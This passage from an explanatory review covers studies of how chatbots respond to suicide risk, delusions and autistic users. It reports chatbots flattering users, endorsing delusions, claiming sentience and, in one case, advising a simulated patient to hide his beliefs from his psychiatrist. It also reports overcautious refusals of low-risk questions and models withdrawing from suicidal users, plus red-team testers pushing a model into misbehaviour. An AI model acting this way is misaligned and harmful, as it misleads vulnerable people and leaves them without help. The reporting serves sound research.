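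Replies also barely improved as the situation became more urgent. The models averaged 70.0% when the user was planning to harm themselves and 71.9% when the user was already acting on the plan. They did worse in conversations of several turns (68.5%) than in single exchanges (74.2%), although the longer conversations may have been harder.

The researchers also asked testers to try to make one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, misbehave in 20 separate, much longer conversations of roughly 40 exchanges each. The testers succeeded in 18, most often by getting the model to tell the user what they wanted to hear. An ordinary user who returns to a chatbot every night may have a similar effect without meaning to.

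### When the chatbot pulls back

A chatbot can also recognise danger and respond by politely ending the conversation, without saying anything harmful. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) found this in OLMo-2-32b, a model whose settings are public. As users showed more signs of suicidal thoughts or behaviour over a conversation, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, which is the opposite of clinical best practice. Judd and colleagues warn that a person may feel dismissed or abandoned and be discouraged from seeking help elsewhere.

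*An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, a summary by Sentio, the therapist-training organisation behind the study, points out that a chatbot's withdrawal is much harder to see than the harms that make headlines. A safety test that looks only for dangerous content would pass a chatbot that withdrew.

Judd and colleagues suggest that other models may behave the same way, but they tested only one model, which is not a leading commercial system. Rein and colleagues found that the 25 models in their study did not give blanket refusals when a user's intention to cause harm was explicit. Several were consistently warm but did little to de-escalate the crisis. Withdrawal may therefore be less common in the leading models of 2026, but neither study measured how often these leading models invite a suicidal user to keep talking.

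### Sophie Rottenberg

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst who died by suicide. In the autumn of 2024 she was looking for work after a career break and complained of anxiety and poor sleep. Her parents thought this made sense for someone worried about her future. By Thanksgiving she was using the word "depression". She told ChatGPT that she was having suicidal thoughts, but did not tell her parents, her therapist or her best friend.

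Her case shows that a person may tell a chatbot what they are hiding from everyone else. Her parents and therapist had to infer her state from partial evidence, but ChatGPT had her own words. This gives a chatbot an unusual opportunity to help, but failing to recognize the person's state or replying inadequately also matters more, because nobody else knows.

One case cannot show whether a different reply would have saved her, whether she would have confided in a person if there had been no chatbot, or how often chatbots help or harm people in her position. A death can lead to a news story and a lawsuit, but the public seldom hears about it when a chatbot persuades someone to call a friend. ChatGPT has also changed since 2024, so her conversations are poor evidence of how it would respond now.

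### Why most alarms would be false

A chatbot that raises the alarm whenever it suspects danger could give many false alarms, because it talks to an enormous number of people who are safe.

The estimate of 1.2 million people a week comes from research that OpenAI published in October 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. It amounts to 0.15% of them. Suppose that a service with 1,000,000 users has the same proportion, and that its detector has a sensitivity of 95%, which means that it flags 95% of the people who are planning suicide. Its specificity is 99%, which means that it correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else. Then:

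- 1,500 users are planning suicide. The detector flags 1,425 of them and misses 75.
- 998,500 users are not. The detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,985 people.
- It flags 11,410 people in all, and 1,425 / 11,410 = 12.5% of the flags are right.

About one flag in eight is therefore correct, even though the detector is right about 99% of users. Safe users are so numerous that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces about seven false alarms for every correct flag. On a crisis service where 10% of users were planning suicide, 91% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

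The 0.15% figure is uncertain because it covers only people whose conversations indicated a plan or intent, and leaves out anyone who hid theirs. If the true figure were 0.5% and the detector were just as good at finding these people, nearly one flag in three would be right. But the detector would probably be worse at finding people who conceal their state, so the improvement would be smaller.

Estimating the rate also requires a detection method, and any such method has errors. Someone who just counted the flags in this example would conclude that 1.14% of users were planning suicide, more than seven times the true figure.

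The example also assumes that the detector checks each person once. If it checks every message, safe users have many more chances to set it off. Someone who sends 50 messages in a week, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one. In practice, the false alarms would be concentrated among fewer people, such as those who often make dark jokes.

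### Why reducing one error increases the other

A detector set to miss fewer people in danger will also raise more false alarms, because people who are safe can get similar risk scores. A novelist's draft of a death scene may score higher than a calm question about wills from someone who has decided to die. Any threshold low enough to flag the question would then flag the draft too.

The following figures are invented but show what happens when the company moves the threshold of the detector in the example:

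| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | In danger and flagged | In danger and missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 99.9% | 1,200 | 300 | 999 | 55% |
| Middle | 95% | 99% | 1,425 | 75 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Low | 99% | 95% | 1,485 | 15 | 49,925 | 3% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 225 more people in danger and adds about 40 false alarms for each of them. Lowering it from middle to low finds another 60 people and adds about 670 false alarms for each.

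Reading the whole conversation instead of a single message could reduce both kinds of error, because the chatbot could then use the novelist's earlier questions about plot and character as evidence.

The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If the chatbot only displays a discreet link to a helpline, showing 670 unnecessary links seems acceptable to reach one more person in danger. If it calls the police, even the high threshold would send them to almost as many safe people as people in danger. Human review would be expensive. At the middle threshold, a service with 800 million weekly users would produce about 9 million flags a week. If each took five minutes to review, the company would need around 19,000 full-time reviewers.

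### What a false alarm costs the user

Some false alarms are refusals to answer low-risk questions. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions, study finds* describes a 2025 study led by Ryan McBain, which compared chatbots' answers with experts' assessments of how risky each question was. Gemini often declined to answer low-risk questions about statistics, which a student or journalist might well ask. ChatGPT frequently refused low-risk questions about treatment, including a request for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts.

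In the same study, ChatGPT and Claude also often answered some dangerous questions directly, so ChatGPT was too cautious with some people and not cautious enough with others. Chatbots agreed with the experts when the risk was very low or very high. Their answers varied most on questions of intermediate risk, where a detector's scores would be expected to overlap.

Rein and colleagues found another case of misplaced caution. One model gave no reply in 7.5% of their conversations, which they attribute to a safety filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user's distress was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. The filter seems to have responded more to agitated language than to danger. The agitated users were also in crisis, so silence was the wrong response, but a test that counts refusals as safe would have given it the top score.

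A person who receives a refusal or a helpline number by mistake may also become more careful about what they write. Someone who mentions a past suicide attempt while talking about a new job, and gets a crisis message in reply, might leave the attempt out next time. The chatbot would then have less information about them if they later became suicidal, and could miss the danger as a result.

The tests described here provide very little evidence of how often chatbots raise false alarms. Every conversation in *DistressBench* involves a crisis, so a model that treated every message as an emergency would lose no points for false alarms. VERA-MH does assess unnecessary warnings, which it classes as less than ideal but unlikely to cause harm. But only 10 of its 100 fictional people are at no risk, whereas OpenAI estimates that more than 99% of real users show no sign of suicidal planning.

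Those ten people, having the recommended two conversations each, give a chatbot only 20 chances to raise a false alarm. A chatbot that raised false alarms in 1% of safe conversations would have an 82% chance of raising none in those 20. Measuring an error rate that low would take thousands of ordinary conversations, including jokes, song lyrics, crime novels and nursing homework, as well as a way to find out which writers were in danger.

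## What happens when the user's own belief is false or uncertain?

A chatbot can correctly infer that a user holds a false belief and wants it confirmed, and then confirm it. Suppose a man writes that his neighbours are signalling to him with their porch light and asks, "I'm right, aren't I?" Both the belief and the wish for agreement are obvious from the message. Agreeing with him gives him what he asked for but makes the belief harder to give up.

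This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A model that wasn't sycophantic might also write about the signals as if they were real if it mistook the message for the opening of a short story and so missed the belief. Better inference would correct that mistake, but it would not stop a model from agreeing with a belief it had correctly inferred.

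In the KaBLE test, models often made the opposite mistake by correcting a false belief when the user had only asked them to acknowledge it. Models may be more likely to fact-check when a question resembles a quiz and to offer support when the conversation is emotional.

Sycophancy probably comes partly from training, in which developers reward the kinds of reply people prefer. It also occurs outside emotional subjects. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites models that gave a wrong answer to a maths question because the user had disputed the right one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after widespread criticism of its sycophancy.

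### When nobody knows the answer

Often nobody can say whether the user's belief is true. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents MentalLoom, a collection of 604 ambiguous social episodes. Models wrote these short accounts to fit both a friendly and an unfriendly interpretation. In one, Alex offers the narrator a concert ticket for Saturday, smiles briefly and looks back at his phone.

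Eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, received every episode in three versions. In the first, the narrator disclosed nothing about their health. In the second, the narrator began by mentioning symptoms of depression, such as feeling low and sleeping badly, and in the third, symptoms of social anxiety, such as avoiding strangers.

The narrator then asked about the same event four times. In the first message, they asked for a list of all plausible explanations. In the next two, they kept going over the event and asked for a few sentences. In the last, they needed a clear answer before they could stop thinking about it. None of the messages added evidence about what the other person meant.

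At the first turn, 30.5% of the explanations were negative when the narrator had disclosed nothing, compared with 38.9% when they had disclosed depression. But the negative explanations weren't necessarily unkind to the narrator. "Alex was stressed" counts as negative because it involves distress, although it doesn't reflect badly on the person he invited.

The researchers therefore used a second score for how favourably the explanations treated the narrator:

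score = average of (direction × certainty)

Direction is +1 if an explanation is favourable or reassuring to the narrator, −1 if it is unfavourable and 0 if it is neither. Certainty is 1/3 for a possible explanation, 2/3 for a likely or preferred one and 1 for a near-certain one. Suppose a model first lists three possibilities: Alex enjoys the narrator's company, he was tired, or he didn't really want the narrator to come. The score is (1/3 + 0 − 1/3) / 3 = 0. Later the model replies that Alex probably enjoys the narrator's company and may have been tired. The score is now (2/3 + 0) / 2, or 33%, although the model has received no new information about Alex.

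The average scores rose in all three versions:

| What the narrator disclosed | First turn | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 16.4% | 9.7% | 17.7% |
| Depression | 4.9% | 17.8% | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| Social anxiety | 5.2% | 20.0% | 20.4% | 23.4% |

The score rose from 4.9% to 20.0% when the narrator disclosed depression, and almost as much when the narrator disclosed nothing. Some of the increase probably comes from the change of request, since a list of every plausible explanation has to include unfriendly ones, while a reply of a few sentences can leave them out. To check this, Fong and colleagues also asked the models the last question without the earlier conversation. The replies were more certain and more favourable to the narrator when the conversation came first, so the request alone doesn't explain the change.

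The models mainly shifted from listing possible explanations to favoring one. When the user disclosed depression, the share of explanations they presented as only possible fell from 96% to 66%. They rarely presented an explanation as certain, except for DeepSeek-V3.1, which did so for 25% of its explanations by the last turn.

Fong and colleagues suggest that the models may treat a repeated question as a sign that the user dislikes uncertainty, and respond with reassurance. A kind interpretation may well be right, and it could help someone whose depression leads them to expect the worst. But the evidence doesn't support the added confidence. A more honest reply to the fourth message would be that the episode doesn't show what Alex meant, and that the narrator could ask him. The study didn't measure how these replies affect people.

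### When support makes a condition worse

Repeated reassurance can be harmful even when it is accurate. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who fears contamination may ask whether a door handle is safe to touch. A truthful "yes" brings relief, but the relief encourages them to ask again the next time they feel afraid, which keeps them from learning to tolerate the doubt.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, describe similar patterns in five conditions. In each, a response that would be kind to most people strengthens whatever keeps the condition going.

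| Condition | What the chatbot does | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | Agrees that neighbours are watching the user | The user shares more elaborate suspicions and becomes more convinced |
| OCD | Reassures the user about contamination | Relief leads to more requests for reassurance, and the checking continues |
| Mania | Shows enthusiasm for plans that leave little time for sleep | The user does more and sleeps less |
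| Depression | Treats the user's withdrawal from others as understandable | The user feels understood but withdraws further |
| Insecure attachment | Responds to "Do you really care about me?" with strong reassurance | The user relies on the chatbot more and keeps asking |

To look for these patterns, the researchers built SIM-VAIL, which tests chatbots with simulated users. They created 30 user profiles by combining the five conditions with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each profile in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another model scored the chatbots' replies on 13 measures of mental health risk.

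Replies were most concerning when the simulated user had psychosis or mania, and they tended to get worse as the conversation went on. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for the Grok models. Grok 4 had the worst overall score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the best, but Claude's score is harder to interpret because the same model also played the users.

Conversations about OCD had the lowest overall scores, but these scores measure concrete danger, according to the scoring guide in the published version, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. A separate score covers reassurance that maintains symptoms, as in the example of the door handle. Conversations about OCD, depression and insecure attachment tended towards this kind of harm and towards dependence on the chatbot, while those about psychosis and mania tended towards stigma and harm to others.

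Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that reducing one of these risks could increase another. For instance, a model that learned to withhold reassurance might become dismissive. The warning is plausible, but it is based on how the scores varied between conversations, which can't show what would happen if a developer changed a model.

### Replaying real conversations

Delusions are false beliefs that people hold firmly despite strong evidence against them. The press uses "AI psychosis" for cases in which people developed delusions while using chatbots heavily. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that this is not a recognised diagnosis, and that researchers have not yet established whether chatbots cause the illness.

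Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm, including delusions, from using chatbots. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers selected 589 stretches of up to about 20 messages and replayed them to current models as follows:

1. The model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply.
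2. GPT-5.1 scores the reply for one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.
3. The researchers set the reply aside. The model then receives the real conversation up to the user's next message, including what the original chatbot wrote.

Every model therefore responds to the same conversations. The table shows how often some models displayed three of the behaviours. Each column uses conversations the researchers chose for that behaviour.

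| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented its own sentience | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7% | 48.9% | 20.6% |
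| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 25.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

Newer or larger models were not always better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, although GPT-5.4 almost never did. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Flash-Lite on delusions, and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than the smaller Haiku. The small model Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm, so a model that avoids agreeing with users does not necessarily help them.

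Every model endorsed fewer delusions than the original chatbots, but this isn't good evidence of progress. About 85% of the original replies, most of them from GPT-4o, endorsed a delusion. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, only 37% of its replies did. They had selected parts of the conversations where the original chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt was likely to look better. The ChatGPT app may also have used memories of earlier conversations, which the test leaves out. If those memories made the original replies worse, the test underestimates how often models endorse delusions in everyday use.

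The scoring method is also imperfect. It agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, so a difference of a few points between two models may mean little.

Additional reasoning made no clear difference to GPT-5.4. Qwen3.5-397B's written reasoning suggests one reason longer thinking doesn't always help. The model often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or role play. In one case, it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was "alive" through the user's love. This looks more like a misreading than sycophancy, because the model treated a sincere belief as role play.

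### Longer conversations can make models better or worse

With up to 20 messages of context, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, this rose to 41.1%. The test scores every reply in a conversation, including replies to messages about something else, so neither figure is a simple error rate. The two figures also aren't fully comparable, because only some of the conversations were long enough to supply 350 earlier messages. Delusional content also became more common as context grew, by about 4 percentage points per 100 messages, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the original chatbot had already produced it.

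*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a study from the City University of New York and King's College London, found that context can also make a model safer. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and talked to an early version of GPT-5 for 116 turns. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee believed he could edit reality.

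The researchers gave this history to five models, which treated the chatbot's side of it as their own earlier replies. Each model then answered new messages from Lee with none of the history, the first 50 turns or all 116 turns. In one message he wanted to stop his medication, and in another he asked whether to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written each reply, scored 195 replies for risk and safety on scales from 0 to 3.

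GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history. GPT-5.2 Instant's risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns. Claude Opus 4.5's risk score was low throughout, and its safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns before falling to 2.47.

The history gave the safer models evidence about Lee that a single message lacked. When GPT-5.2 had no history and Lee announced that he was an administrator of the simulation, it treated the claim as a metaphor and offered to help him write a creative manifesto. When it had the history, it quoted his earlier statements back to him as reasons for concern.

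This may also explain why the two studies' results differ in direction. Lee's first 50 turns show that he is ill, whereas the users' state in *DelusionEval* may already be clear from the 20 messages that every model sees. If so, hundreds more messages would add little evidence but give the model more examples of agreement to imitate. Claude's slight decline between 50 and 116 turns fits this explanation, but the explanation remains a guess because the studies used different models and conversations.

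Nicholls and colleagues also separated flattery from validation, which they define as accepting the delusion as true. Both are commonly called sycophancy, but they didn't reliably occur together. Some of the most harmful replies contained no praise and took the simulation for granted. Training a model to stop complimenting people could therefore leave the more dangerous kind of agreement in place.

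Given the full history, Gemini advised Lee not to tell his psychiatrist about his "awakening". When the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test and asked for an assessment, it identified its failure to respond to signs of a mental health crisis. As in *SimpleToM*, the model could make the right inference when asked but had not used it earlier.

The study is limited because it covers one fictional man with one central delusion, and most of the results rest on a single reply to each message. The researchers generated five more replies in each of two cases, and these were largely consistent with the originals.

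### What each kind of conversation can show

Real transcripts are the only direct record of how a delusion develops in conversation with a chatbot. They contain personal details and odd phrasing that a scriptwriter probably wouldn't invent. But the people in *DelusionEval* took part because they had come to harm, so their conversations can't be used to estimate how common such harm is.

OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 out of 800 million. Many of them would presumably have had these symptoms anyway, since delusional beliefs are not especially rare in the general population. Neither the transcripts nor the estimate can show how many people would have stayed well without a chatbot.

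Replaying a transcript allows a fair comparison between models, but the user can't react to the new reply. If a model questions the belief early on, a real person might reconsider, argue or leave. In the replay, the person's next message still responds to the original chatbot. The transcript also contains many of that chatbot's mistakes, which the model being tested might never have made.

Because simulated users can react, researchers can see whether a conversation escalates or recovers. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as giving the same condition to users with different aims. But SIM-VAIL's simulated users had instructions to steer the conversation towards their aim without revealing it. The results show which situations cause trouble for a model, but not how often those situations arise. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) instead gives fifteen models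 the same 30 messages from a user who is gradually becoming psychotic. This makes the models easier to compare but removes the user's ability to react.

None of these methods measures whether a person becomes more convinced of a false belief. To measure that, researchers would have to ask consenting users how sure they are of the belief before and after a conversation, and follow them for some time. It would be unethical to assign people with delusions to a chatbot that agrees with them, but researchers could instead compare two careful ways of disagreeing.

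### Acknowledging a belief without endorsing it

Clinicians who treat delusions try to take the person's distress seriously without confirming the belief behind it. Flatly contradicting the person may end the conversation, and agreeing may strengthen the delusion. A good reply to the man with the neighbours might be that feeling watched in your own home sounds frightening, that the light probably has an ordinary explanation, and that he should tell his doctor how little he has been sleeping.

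GPT-5.2 did something similar when Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family. It declined to present the simulation as fact and instead drafted a letter in which Lee tells them that his thoughts have been frightening and that he can't cope alone. This letter addressed his wish to be understood and might have brought him help, although a real person in his state might have refused to send it.

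Gemini often tried to keep Lee safe by arguing as if his delusion were true. For example, it urged him to stay on his medication because this would protect his ability to record glitches in the simulation. This approach might work for a day, but it confirms the delusion and makes his safety depend on it. If Lee decided that he could record more glitches without the medication, he would lose the reason Gemini had given him to take it.

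When a chatbot has already agreed with a delusion, a sudden change of position can also feel like a betrayal. Claude usually admitted that it had helped build the story, explained why it was stopping, and urged Lee to call someone he trusted. But it sometimes failed to challenge the delusion. In one reply with the full history, it assured Lee that it was not denying his awakening, then argued that recruiting followers could hurt people.

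Nobody knows which style works best with real patients. GPT-5.2 was more distant and gave long, structured replies, which Lee might have found cold. Claude was warmer, which could have made him more willing to listen, or more attached to the chatbot than to the people it was urging him to call.

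## Can a model interpret other people for autistic users without misreading the users themselves?

Autistic people who ask chatbots what someone else meant, or how their own words will sound, often find the answers useful, but hardly anyone has checked whether they are right. Models also make assumptions about the users, and a user who mentions being autistic may get much more cautious advice.

### Two people to interpret

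Suppose an autistic employee proposes a new rota, and her manager replies, "Interesting, let's come back to this." She pastes the reply into a chatbot and asks what he meant. He may be busy, or he may be politely turning her down. The chatbot has to estimate his intention and work out what she wants to know, which could be whether to raise the idea again or whether she has annoyed him.

If the employee then asks the chatbot to check her reply to her manager, it has to predict how he will read the draft without changing what she means. It could misjudge him and make her drop a good idea, or misread her and leave her with a pleasant message that no longer makes her point. A therapist's client can correct a wrong guess about themselves, but the manager isn't in this conversation to do that, and the employee is asking because she isn't sure what he meant.

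*TwIPS* (2024) describes a texting app that helps with both tasks. Eight autistic people tried it in a laboratory and found it a convenient way to clarify messages, better than tone indicators (short tags such as "/s" for sarcasm). It also helped them reflect on their own writing style.

### The double empathy problem

In 2012 Damian Milton proposed that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because each side has its own habits of expression and expects the other to share them. He called this the double empathy problem. Many people would instead see an app that interprets others for autistic users as making up for something those users lack.

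*NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks, "Can you open the window?" An autistic listener may take this as a question about ability and answer "yes". The speaker failed to predict how the listener would understand the question, and could have avoided the problem by asking directly, but people usually conclude only that the listener missed the request.

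Non-autistic people may have trouble recognising autistic people's facial expressions and understanding their mental states, according to research summarised in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026). Non-autistic people also tend to view autistic people less favourably, and some would rather avoid them.

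If autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, a tool that changes only the autistic person's behaviour addresses half the problem. It may also encourage masking (suppressing autistic traits to fit in), which is tiring and can seriously harm mental health.

The theory also gives a reason to doubt the model's reading of its user. Models probably learn mostly from text by non-autistic writers, so they may misjudge autistic users in the same ways non-autistic people do. *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication* (Haroon, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this. The tested model's responses treated non-autistic styles of communication as preferable and, in conversations prone to conflict, placed the blame on the autistic person.

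### What users report

In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the broadest picture of everyday use. They collected 6,013 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism, then used a language model to help remove irrelevant ones, which left 3,984. They searched these for benefits and risks that self-identified autistic users described from their own experience.

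Translation between autistic and non-autistic styles was the largest group of benefits, with 86 of the 239 items the researchers recorded (36%). Help with starting and organising tasks came second, with 58. These are counts of coded items, so they don't show what share of users benefited.

One user wanted to tell a colleague that they had raised a problem three times that week and got only vague answers. ChatGPT turned this into a calm note asking the colleague to take the lead. Another user pasted in messages to check them for "subtle gaslighting". Checking messages this way is riskier because the model has only the messages the user chose to paste, and the question reveals which answer the user expects. A sycophantic model could confirm an unfounded suspicion about a friend, but a model that dismissed every suspicion could fail someone whose partner was manipulating them.

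Ma and colleagues list reinforced delusions among the risks, but the posts they quote are weak evidence of this risk. In most of them, people warn that ChatGPT agrees with users who diagnose themselves as autistic, and such a diagnosis may be correct. One user learned from ChatGPT that they might be autistic and received a professional diagnosis a year later.

The evidence on masking is more direct. One user relied on ChatGPT so heavily that they could no longer send an email without it, and felt that algorithms were talking to people through them, which they called "the ultimate masking". Another user, however, found it refreshing not to have to mask with an AI, because it wouldn't take offence at a blunt reply. A chatbot can therefore help people mask more around others while also giving them a break from masking when they talk to it.

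The researchers could not confirm that the people who posted were autistic or had written the posts themselves. The posts also leave out most people who can't write fluently, including many who need speech devices.

### Liking the advice and getting good advice

*It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) compared a chatbot's advice with a person's. Eleven autistic adults each asked about their own difficulties at work in four chats of up to ten minutes, two with GPT-4 and two with a graduate student pretending to be a chatbot. Nine of the eleven preferred GPT-4. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well it understood them at 6.05 on average, compared with 4.75 for the student.

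GPT-4 initially wrote longer answers and replied slightly faster than the student, so the researchers matched its length and speed to the student's for the last five participants. The gap in perceived understanding grew, with scores of 6.11 and 4.22.

But participants' reasons had little to do with whether GPT-4 had judged their situation correctly. Nine praised its formatting, and its numbered lists made them feel it had understood the question. The student often asked for more information before answering, which seven participants found off-putting. GPT-4 usually guessed the missing details and answered at once, although four participants worried about these guesses. Asking is less likely to lead to a misreading, so a developer who relied on these ratings might train a chatbot to guess when it should ask.

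A counsellor who trains autistic job-seekers then read the conversations. She often found GPT-4's advice close to her own, and she called its suggestion to keep written records of a dispute "perfect". Other advice depended on abilities or circumstances the user might not have. One person was told to "be approachable" without an explanation of what that involves. Advice about difficult meetings also tended to be written as if they would go well, which would leave the user unprepared if a supervisor refused a request.

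Preferring a chatbot isn't unique to autistic people. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a language model or a person. They judged the model more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and it was also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between people who talked to the model, a person or nobody.

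The counsellor's review is the closest any of these studies comes to checking whether the model was right. She was one expert judging advice from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and she could not know what a participant's supervisor had meant by a remark.

Only the sender can say what a message meant, so researchers could ask people to explain messages they had sent, then compare these explanations with the chatbot's interpretation and the autistic reader's own first guess. For drafts, they could ask the recipients how the message came across. Oded and colleagues' study of emotional stories also used the storyteller's own report as the standard. Without such a comparison, a chatbot could get excellent ratings even if it interpreted its users' colleagues less accurately than the users themselves did.

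### Should users say that they are autistic?

Only two participants in the workplace study told GPT-4 that they were autistic. It then gave them less advice that required masking, such as making eye contact, but still gave some. It also suggested that one user disclose their autism at work, which can be risky.

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured how models' answers change when users disclose that they are autistic. They wrote a dilemma for each of twelve common stereotypes about autistic people. For the stereotype that autistic people are introverted, a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. Six models produced 120 variations of each dilemma, then answered them with and without a statement such as "I am autistic", giving 345,000 answers in total.

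Disclosure made the models about 2.4 times as likely, on average, to advise declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed most, from 15.5% of answers to 74.4%. The researchers express such changes as a gap:

gap = (larger percentage − smaller percentage) / larger percentage

For Claude this is (74.4 − 15.5) / 74.4 = 0.79. The measure can make small changes look large, so the raw percentages are worth checking. A rise from 5% to 10% gives the same gap (0.5) as a rise from 40% to 80%.

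Most of the models also became more likely to advise users to stick with familiar choices, avoid confrontation and stay home instead of going on a date. Disclosure had a statistically significant effect in half of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, but it made little difference to dilemmas about honesty or low intelligence.

Some change in the advice is reasonable when a user discloses that they are autistic. If autistic people are more likely on average to find an evening in a noisy bar exhausting, this user is more likely to as well. But the model can't tell from the label whether the user is lonely, enjoys these colleagues or has already turned them down twice. The experiment can't show how much the advice should have changed, because it involved no real user whose evening could go well or badly.

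The eleven autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed disagreed about cautious advice from models. One was furious that a model discouraged a user from asking someone out, and another thought the same advice made sense. A third welcomed caution because they did not want a chatbot to push them into burnout. Some changed their minds after reading a model's explanation, including one who had assumed the reasoning was condescending and then found that it was about the user's comfort. The explanation may have corrected an unfair assumption, but it may also have made a blanket rule look like personal advice.

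Not disclosing autism can also do harm. In their study of bias, Haroon and colleagues found that mentioning autism or neurodiversity reduced the model's prejudice in some scenarios. Perhaps a model is more likely to interpret a blunt message as hostile when it has no information that explains the bluntness. If so, disclosure could help when a user asks who caused an argument but do harm when they ask whether to go to a party.

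Most interviewees would still disclose their autism. Some suggested asking the same question with and without the disclosure and comparing the answers, or describing relevant traits instead of naming the diagnosis. "I'd like to get to know my colleagues, but an hour in a loud room is my limit" gives the model far more information than "I am autistic", and supports advice to go for an hour. But users then have to know what is relevant and explain it every time, unless the chatbot remembers it or asks.

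### How a model imagines autistic people

Park and colleagues looked for the assumptions behind such advice by having GPT-4o-mini play four students with a joint assignment. In each of 120 simulations, one student was autistic and the other three knew it. Each student took the autistic role 30 times, and the researchers questioned the characters after every conversation.

| What the character reported | Non-autistic character, about an autistic partner | Autistic character, about a non-autistic partner |
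|---|---|---|
| Treated the partner differently because of autism, or its absence | 77.0% | 38.6% |
| Had difficulties because the partner was autistic, or was not | 34.9% | 75.5% |

The model portrayed autistic students as struggling and the other students as making allowances for them. When the question did not mention autism, non-autistic characters reported difficulties with autistic partners 58.2% of the time and with each other 43.2%. The autistic characters hardly noticed any special treatment, rating it 2.18 out of 10, although the others usually admitted to giving it.

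These numbers alone don't prove bias. A real autistic student might also report more difficulties when outnumbered three to one, and the researchers had no real groups for comparison. Several of the questions mentioned autism as a possible cause, which could have led the model to cite it. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024. The results do fit the advice that Wohn and colleagues recorded, since a model that portrays autistic people as struggling in company might also advise them to avoid it.

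### Whose behaviour should a tool change?

The strongest trial of a social-skills chatbot tested Noora, which Stanford University developed to train autistic people. Noora makes a statement such as "I'm feeling really tired lately". The user decides whether it is positive, neutral or negative, then replies. Noora praises the reply or suggests a more sympathetic one. According to Stanford University's *AI social coach offers support to people with autism* (2025), people checked all 330 opening statements in advance, so Noora never invents one during a session.

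Thirty autistic people aged 11 to 35 took part in a trial of Noora. Half were randomly assigned to use it for four weeks, doing ten exercises a day, five days a week, and the rest joined a waiting list. Before and after the four weeks, each participant had a 20-minute video conversation with a person. *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the share of empathetic replies in these conversations rose from 16.67% to 50.94% among Noora's users and hardly changed among those on the waiting list. Three hospital interns also improved in conversations with their job coaches.

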